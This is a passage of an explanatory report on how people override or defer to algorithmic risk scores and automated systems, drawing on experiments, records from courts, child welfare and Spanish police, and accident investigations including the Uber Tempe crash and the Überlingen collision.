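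*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people aged 25 or under from nine countries who had attended university. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw advice and could change their answer. In easier rounds where an AI contradicted the first answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. These percentages include rounds where the AI was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice.

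Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped, but the cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds. The other group identified 52%, about the same as guessing, so they had good reason to accept advice. The cadets also took part in 2025 and the others in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But they had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the description did not help the cadets tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

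### How earlier experiments found both too much trust and too little

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would perform. Participants chose between relying on a statistical model and relying on a human forecaster, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human.

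*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. About a third of participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, while about three-quarters chose it when they could move each forecast by up to ten points. Participants were almost as willing to use it when the limit was two points. Allowing small adjustments may therefore reduce undue distrust, but it is a poor safeguard against a serious error. A doctor with a two-point limit could not raise the 79-year-old man's risk from 3.4% to the 17% that his confusion implies.

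Paul Robinette and colleagues found the opposite problem, too much trust in a machine, in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot guided 26 people to a meeting room, and half of them saw it navigate badly on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot's directions to an unfamiliar exit. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people did not leave the way they had come in.

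Participants in both experiments saw a machine fail, but only Dietvorst's became less willing to rely on it. They could choose calmly between two forecasters, while Robinette's had to act in a smoky corridor and may have assumed that an emergency robot knew something they did not. These differences could explain the contrast, though neither experiment tested this.

Experts can also defer too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

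Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would protect people from a biased model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), 457 American clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure and were right 73% of the time without AI. A biased model, such as one that always diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had supposedly used, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. The difference between the two results could be due to chance.

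### When a person and a machine do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, which supplied 370 comparisons. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

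The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI did, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. There was also an average loss of 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, and a gain of 0.19, which was not statistically significant, on tasks that involved creating something.

Two tasks from a single study illustrate the pattern.

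| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. On this view, people who could barely detect fake reviews also could not tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

A doctor who is less accurate than the software could still make useful overrides, because the doctor may know a fact that the software lacks. These results do not rule this out, since people and the AI judged the same review or picture in both tasks.

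The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new studies and extract their results. As of 26 October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Results were better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, but other differences between the studies could explain this.

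The new analysis is weaker evidence about risk scores than its size suggests, because it leaves out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which include many of the tools that hospitals and courts use. Its audits were also small, covering 30 papers at each stage. Still, two nearly separate sets of experiments have produced the same pattern, so the pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to older software.

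### Tested ways to improve overrides

A useful remedy has to increase justified overrides without increasing unjustified ones too much. A general warning that the software may be wrong could increase both.

*Judging before seeing the score.* A person who forms her own view first should be less likely to anchor on the machine's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested this with 70 clinicians and written cases. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% without AI. The first two scores did not differ significantly in statistical terms. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who judged first. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial cannot show whether judging first helps people reject wrong advice.

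The AI also anchored on the clinicians' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A second opinion like this can repeat a clinician's mistake and appear to confirm it. The software should therefore complete its analysis before it receives the clinician's answer.

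*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors each received six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of them with serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The trial tested both cues together, so either one could have produced the gain. The light may be green when the advice is wrong if all the models make the same mistake. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant overall effect from showing an AI's confidence.

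*Explanations.* The evidence that explanations help is mixed. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers. In the simulated intensive-care ward, 19 doctors wore working eye-tracking glasses. They looked at the AI's screen more often when its recommendation was unsafe, but they did not look more often at the explanations on it. Explanations can help when they reveal bad reasoning, such as a model's reliance on a patient's age to diagnose pneumonia. They help less when the software lacks a relevant fact, such as the 79-year-old man's confusion.

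In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with a diagnostic aid. Those whose training included rare failures of the aid checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. General instruction may not be enough, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice. That trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm from flawed advice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends practising with deliberately wrong advice, which is closer to Bahner's approach.

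In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked online participants to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to wait 30 seconds for its suggestion, some had to answer first, and some saw the suggestion only if they asked for it. Together, these three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did, but did not eliminate it. The main comparison pooled the designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the delay. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A 30-second wait might be tolerable for a planned discharge, but a driver can't wait that long.

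The traffic light has the most direct support for medical advice because its trial randomised doctors and included deliberate errors, but that support comes from a single trial of written cases. Recording the doctor's judgement before she sees the score also lets a hospital tell later which decisions the software changed, even if it does not improve accuracy.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

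Many participants in these experiments have little reason to check the machine carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four others. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Among the nine, studies that also tested experts this way found much weaker effects than those that, for example, paid online workers to predict reoffending. Experiments on people unfamiliar with a task may therefore exaggerate how much professionals would defer to the machine.

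Professionals also face consequences, such as lawsuits, that are absent from an experiment with simulated patients. A doctor whose patient dies may have to defend her decision in court, whether she overrode the software or followed it. Fear of blame can make her more or less willing to override it.

Workload probably makes automation bias worse. The intensive-care doctors had no time limit and saw one patient at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Overriding a system on a busy ward can also take extra effort, such as making a phone call, filling in a form and arguing about beds.

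Experiments also make failures far too common. A third of the recommendations in the simulated ward were unsafe, because researchers who planted one error in a thousand would need thousands of doctors. Suppose only one in 100 recommendations were unsafe and doctors stopped the same shares of safe and unsafe ones as before. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones, so 97% of their overrides would be unjustified. Managers who saw that record might discourage overrides, which would let more unsafe recommendations through.

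Doctors would also change their behaviour as they got used to software that was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Everett and colleagues' clinicians worked through their cases in about an hour, but a ward doctor may see the same risk score every day for years, and may learn its weaknesses or stop examining patients it rates as low-risk.

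## Records of overrides in courts, child protection and policing

Courts, child-protection agencies and police forces have used risk scores for years, and their records show what people do with the scores in real cases. These records are harder to interpret than an experiment in which researchers plant the errors, because there is no list of which overrides were right.

Selective labels add to the difficulty, because a court learns how a defendant behaves before trial only if the judge releases him. The court can therefore discover mistakes among a bail judge's lenient overrides but not among her harsh ones. A court that counted only the mistakes it could see would conclude that she should detain more people.

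### How random assignment helps

Some courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, which partly solves this problem because every judge then gets a similar mix of defendants. In an invented example, three judges each see 1,000 defendants whom the software would release, and misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again.

| Judge | Defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
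|---|---|---|
| Strict | 700 | 10% |
| Moderate | 800 | 11% |
| Lenient | 900 | 12% |

The misconduct rate rises by one percentage point with every extra 100 releases, so a judge who released all 1,000 defendants would probably see a rate of about 13%, or 130 people. The strict judge released 70 of those 130. The other 60 must be among the 300 she detained, so the rate in that group is 20%. She was right that the people she detained were riskier than average, though 240 of them would not have committed misconduct if released.

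To compare the judge with the software, researchers apply a stricter cut-off score so that the software would also release only 700 people, those with the lowest scores. If the misconduct rate among them would have been 8%, and the judge's rate was higher, the software chose better than she did. Researchers keep the number of releases equal because a judge may detain people at a different level of risk than the software does, which doesn't make her worse at predicting misconduct.

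The method assumes that the trend across judges continues up to the point where everyone is released. It also estimates rates for groups, so it can't show whether a particular detained man would have come back for his trial.

### Bail judges who overrule the software

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this method to 37,855 cases in a large American city, heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The software scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

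The software recommended detention in only about 16% of cases, so harsh overrides (detaining someone the software recommended releasing) were slightly more common than lenient ones (the reverse), at roughly 100 and 86 per 1,000 cases. More than half of the overrides therefore had unobservable outcomes. Without using the random assignment, Angelova and colleagues could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the software.

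An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the software when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. At the same release rate, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among the people released by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random.

The better judges overrode about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data. The two groups were alike in age, politics and years on the bench, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how the two groups used facts that the software ignored. Judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report listed the facts behind the score, along with others such as the defendant's address and any warning from a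 court officer that he might threaten a witness.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to the officers' warnings, which predicted more. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on release had been accused of a serious violent crime, detaining more low-risk defendants with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, they placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race than did the better judges, who stressed mental health, drug use and money.

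A court could not use these results to pick the best tenth of its judges and let only them overrule the software, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of judges who override well much more reliably than they could identify those judges.

### Sentencing in Virginia and Pennsylvania

The bail judges could lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges can also consider blame and punishment, so one who departs from a risk score may agree with the prediction but still think it a poor reason for a longer sentence.

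*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied the introduction of risk scores for felony sentencing in Virginia. According to the paper's 2019 version, defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones, but judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Stevenson noted in a lecture abstract that imprisonment did not fall either, although the state had told judges that it should (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, 2021).

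Stevenson and Doleac think the judges systematically departed from the recommendations because they had other aims. Leniency toward young defendants is a likely example. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) summarises evidence that young people in Virginia would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the tool. A judge may consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 45-year-old, even if the 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend. But judges used the same discretion to sentence Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. Pruss also cites a Kentucky study in which bail judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

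Pruss's own research concerns a Pennsylvania tool that judges hardly used. Since July 2020, the software has added up points for facts such as age (five for someone under 21, none for someone over 49) and sorted defendants into low, typical or high risk. The judge sees neither the total nor the category. After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission reduced the display to a small box. It reads "Additional Information" if the defendant is at either low or high risk, without indicating which, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a background report.

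The 15 judges Pruss interviewed overwhelmingly ignored the tool, and even firm supporters of risk assessment criticised it. She gives three organisational reasons: counties already had their own habits about ordering background reports, the commission had removed much of the tool's content, and judges had received little useful information about it. Only 17% of the judges she approached agreed to an interview, and she suspects that these judges knew more about such tools than most. The commission's early analysis also found no effect on sentencing. The tool never showed judges a risk estimate, so ignoring it should not be counted as overriding one.

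### A fault that showed caseworkers the wrong scores

The best field evidence in favour of human discretion comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for each report, based on the predicted chances that the authorities will remove a child from home and that the family will be reported again. If the removal score is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

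Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries were returning zeros in place of real information about families, which made some of the software's scores too low and others too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

Workers who followed the screen blindly would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often, whatever their correct score. The table shows what happened when the screen displayed a score between 11 and 15.

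| Correct score | Share investigated | Share of those investigated whom the agency took on |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than displayed | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Same or lower | About 30% | 15% |

Some families should have triggered the rule about a supervisor's approval but were shown with a lower score. Workers investigated these families about as often as those with a correct warning, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

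Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families with a displayed warning and 57% of those whose warning was an error. At lower scores, they treated families with inflated scores much like other families with the same displayed score. Some parents therefore probably faced an investigation because of the fault.

The workers paid at least some attention to the tool. After its launch, the share of reports investigated rose from 58% to 71% among those that should have carried a warning, while the overall share stayed at about 45%.

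This evidence is unusual because researchers could not ethically show false scores to people deciding whether children are in danger. The fault showed them false scores by accident, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could calculate the correct score for every family. Using the correct scores largely avoids the problem of selective labels, since they exist whether or not anyone investigated the family. The last column of the table is still subject to that problem because it covers only families that workers chose to investigate.

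Even a correct score is only a prediction. The workers recovered information that the software had lost, which doesn't prove that they could improve on software that was working properly. Conditions also favoured them, because they could look up the correct records themselves and had learned the job without a score.

Some of the apparent errors may not have been errors at the time of the call, because the recalculated scores could reflect later changes in information about a family, including who the suspected abuser is. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered less than the zeros. A later study of the same fault, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), found no evidence that more experienced workers were better at compensating for the errors. Workers who have never done the job without a score might still be worse at this.

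### Caseworkers who explained the score away

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports. The county had chosen at random which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Teams that could see the score looked at it only after they had discussed the report and reached a view.

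The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but dismissed those in the middle. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which was below 5% for scores under 9 and reached 35% for a score of 20. Nobody in the transcripts discussed these percentages. A middling score could have helped the teams decide whether to investigate if they had agreed on a threshold, such as a 10% risk.

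Caseworkers questioned a score only when it differed from their own decision, and then they usually looked for faults in the software. They argued that it relied too much on a family's past, gave too much weight to factors such as alcohol, or lacked context. Some of this criticism was correct, since the software didn't use the new report at all. But caseworkers were wrong to expect parents' criminal records to raise the score, because the software didn't use those either.

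A high score changed only two decisions, both in favour of investigating. In one, the team was about to close a report of physical abuse when it saw the score of 16. Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between the scores and the teams' decisions. This is surprising even if everyone ignored the scores, because the caseworkers and the software both drew on the family's history. Perhaps the teams were judging how serious the new allegation was, while the software predicted what the authorities would do over two years. The sample may also have been too small to reveal a weak association.

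The transcripts record reasons but not what later happened to the children, so they can't show whether the teams were right. An Allegheny worker who corrected a faulty score might have given the same reasons as a Douglas County worker who wrongly dismissed a good one. The Douglas County recordings also come from early in the tool's use, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would watch them.

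Researchers can learn more about outcomes by randomly choosing the cases in which staff see the score. They can then compare all the families in the two groups, whatever staff decided, which avoids selective labels. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a trial of this kind with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see the score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and foster placements and had fewer later reports of maltreatment. Little changed for children at lower risk. The trial suggests that a score can help children even when staff can reject it, although reports are an imperfect measure of harm and the trial doesn't show whether the rejections themselves helped.

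### Spanish police and partner violence

VioGén is the Spanish police's system for protecting women from violence by partners and former partners. Officers ask the woman a series of questions and enter her answers into the software, which assigns a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. The police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments by January 2025, according to the Spanish Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

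Eticas, a Barcelona organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's risk level in 95% of cases. The rules then in force favoured caution by letting officers raise the level but not lower it, so the other 5% would have been increases. *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (Spain in English, 2025) reports that a *New York Times* investigation also found that police relied heavily on the score.

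The newspaper examined 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed and found that 55 of them had been rated at negligible or low risk. About 83% of active cases had those ratings when the investigation appeared, so women with low ratings were less likely to be killed than women with higher ones, as expected if the software ranks danger at all. But the low-rated group was so large that it still contained most of the deaths. Officers would have had to pick out a few dozen women among many thousands with the same rating, and the killings alone can't show how many of those women had given a warning sign that an officer could have recognised.

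The current version, VioGén-2, went into use in October 2024 (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025). A new protocol introduced in mid-2025 requires police to alert judges and prosecutors to cases that could become more serious or even lethal. It also abolished the lowest risk level, "no appreciable risk" (El Periódico de Ceuta, *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*). The four remaining levels are low, medium, high and extreme, and each carries compulsory protection measures (Spain's Interior Ministry, *Datos estadísticos*, 2026). Removing the lowest level can give more women some protection, but it doesn't make the software better at identifying who is in danger.

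Women rated low-risk have continued to die. In March 2026, the Madrid regional government said that three of the last four women allegedly killed by partners or former partners in the region had been classed as low-risk, and it asked the national government to review the questionnaires (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Four deaths are too few to judge the new version. The regional government also said that only five of the 13 women killed in Spain so far that year had previously gone to the police, so a better questionnaire might not have helped the other eight.

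Spain's Interior Ministry has a board that regularly evaluates fatal cases, according to its *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*. Martínez, García and colleagues note in *Policía predictiva* that the little available evidence suggests VioGén reduces repeat violence, but they complain that outside researchers lack the data to detect problems or propose improvements. To judge the officers' overrides, researchers would need to know which women had their risk level raised and what happened to similar women whose level was not raised. Even then, successful protection would make women in danger look safe, as intensive care made the pneumonia patients with asthma look low-risk.

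### Why the findings disagree

The Allegheny workers overrode the software well and most of the bail judges did so badly, partly because they had different information. The workers could open the records that the software had misread, and a low score for a family with a long history would have looked wrong to anyone who checked. The bail judges had a few extra facts of uncertain value, and most judges weighed those facts wrongly. A Spanish officer may have less to add than she thinks if her impression comes mainly from the answers she has just typed into the software.

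Whether people catch an error also depends on its kind. A missing input leaves a mismatch between the file and the score, but when the inputs are correct and the prediction is wrong, there may be no mismatch to find until the harm occurs. The direction of the error matters as well. Allegheny workers were better at correcting scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of mistaken sentencing recommendations in Maryland that found something like the reverse. Judges there tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. A hotline worker may fear missing an abused child more than troubling an innocent family. That fear has some basis. Grimon and Mills calculate in *Better Together?* (2025) that most children in California with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report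 that nobody investigated.

Incentives can change how people use a score without making them better at spotting its errors. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. The judges soon went back to their usual behaviour, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The economist Alex Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges who followed the software would be blamed less if the defendant reoffended. In Spain, an officer who accepts a low rating is similarly protected from blame, while raising the rating commits colleagues to extra work.

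The studies also measure success differently. The bail study counts missed court dates and arrests. It keeps the number of releases equal, so it doesn't test whether the court detains too many people. The Virginia study measures reoffending and imprisonment, although a judge may have been aiming for a fair punishment. Both child-protection tools predict whether officials will remove a child, which is only a proxy for harm. A caseworker who closes a report with a score of 19 could be right that the child was safe at home even if officials later remove the child.

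## Accident and incident investigations

Records from courts and agencies rarely show why a particular override went wrong. Accident investigators can often find out, because cars and aircraft store what the software calculated and what people did, sometimes timed to a fraction of a second. Their reports also show how much time a person had to act, which in some cases was too little for anyone to react.

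### A stopped car that asked for help

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped. An empty self-driving car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, approached from the other direction and stopped.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations that it cannot enforce. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident involving a Waymo car. After three other cars drove past the bus, the Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car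 then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same, but there was no crash.

The car correctly stopped and referred a doubtful case to a human assistant, whose answer then led it to take the wrong action. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant gave that answer, and its preliminary account does not include what the assistant could see or how long the answer took.

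The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. An assistant who recognised the bus but could not make out the lights might have answered "No". A safer question would be "Can you see that the stop arms are folded away?", because an assistant with a poor view would answer "No" and the car would stay where it was.

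Human error explains only some of the incidents. Waymo described an earlier fault to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo linked 12 police citations to this fault. It finished updating the software on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December.

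The incidents continued. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Austin's school district had documented 23 by late January and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The remote assistant made the mistake eight weeks after Waymo finished the update.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the update was adequate. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That doesn't prove the update failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Most incidents could have happened after the fix even if they had become rarer. Waymo says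 it has received no citations since March 2026, though schools were closed for part of that time.

None of these inquiries has produced a final finding. NHTSA closed its original evaluation and replaced it with the recall query, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NTSB still listed the Austin case as under investigation in September 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the self-driving safety researcher Koopman expects a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began, or between January 2027 and January 2028.

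### Driving a robotaxi from elsewhere

Waymo's remote staff normally provide guidance to the car and do not drive it. Tesla lets remote operators steer and accelerate its robotaxis, and has reported five crashes that happened while an operator was driving.

| Date | City | Speed | What the car hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | 8 mph | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb |
| January 2026 | Austin | 9 mph | A construction barricade |
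| May 2026 | Houston | 2 mph | A hidden tree stump |
| August 2026 | Dallas | 0.4 mph | A parked SUV |
| August 2026 | Austin | 1 mph | A dumpster |

The details of the first three crashes come from Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), and those of the other two from UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026). Both articles rely on Tesla's own descriptions in reports it filed with NHTSA. No independent investigator has published a finding on the causes.

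In the January crash, a safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation. According to Tesla's narrative, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), the remote operator took over while the car was stopped and drove it straight ahead into the barricade. There was no emergency, so the operator could have left the car where it was.

Noah Goodall, an independent researcher, suggested in WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* that a poor view or a delayed picture might explain such mistakes. At 9 mph a car covers about 4 metres a second, so if the picture and the steering command together take half a second to travel, the car moves about 2 metres before it responds. Low speeds limit the damage, but they don't help an operator whose view of an obstacle is blocked or unclear.

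Waymo has a much narrower tool for moving a stuck car. According to a Waymo letter quoted by Electrek, a specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo wrote in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

### When there are only seconds

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

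| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The radar detects her, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 seconds | The software calculates that she is in the car's path and begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ends, the car begins to slow, and an alarm sounds |
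| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore failed to recognise that she was steadily crossing the road, and could not calculate a collision accurately. Its designers had also not allowed it to classify anyone away from a crossing as a pedestrian.

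Uber had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms and the operator could take over. But the car alerted the operator only when the delay ended. If the car had braked fully 1.2 seconds before impact, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 17 mph.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car was travelling at 44 mph, or nearly 20 metres a second. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked equally hard would have needed about 57 metres to stop, a distance the car covered in 2.9 seconds. The radar had detected Herzberg well before the car was that close. The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact.

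The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had supervised its operators poorly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one. The design required a person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving and then respond faster than the software.

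A driver who is doing something else needs time to look up and understand the road before steering or braking. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), drivers took a median of 4.6 seconds to take back control when they had no other task, and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. The slowest took more than 25 seconds. The situations were not urgent, so drivers would probably react faster in an emergency, but they might also respond badly.

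Remote staff have even less chance of preventing a sudden collision. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car that had been travelling at 17 mph hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked to below 6 mph before the impact, which would take about 0.7 seconds at the braking rate used above. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote assistant called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. The car would have hit the girl before a person in another state saw her. Only the software, or people who decided beforehand how fast the car should drive near a school, could have reduced the harm.

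### Two instructions in the sky over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two planes are on course to collide, TCAS tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, described the sequence of events in its 2004 report.

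| Time before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds | TCAS warns both crews about nearby traffic |
| 43 seconds | The air traffic controller tells the Russian crew to descend |
| 36 seconds | TCAS tells the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend |
| 29 seconds | The controller repeats his instruction to descend |
| 13 seconds | The DHL crew reports that it is descending, but the controller misses the message |

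The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended. The Russian co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The crew had half a minute to change course, far longer than the Uber operator had, but the BFU found that the rules and manuals on which instruction took priority were incomplete and partly contradictory.

The controller had the worse information. He was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, and didn't know what advisories either crew had received from TCAS. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision warning and disrupted his telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and repeatedly tried to phone him, but could not get through.

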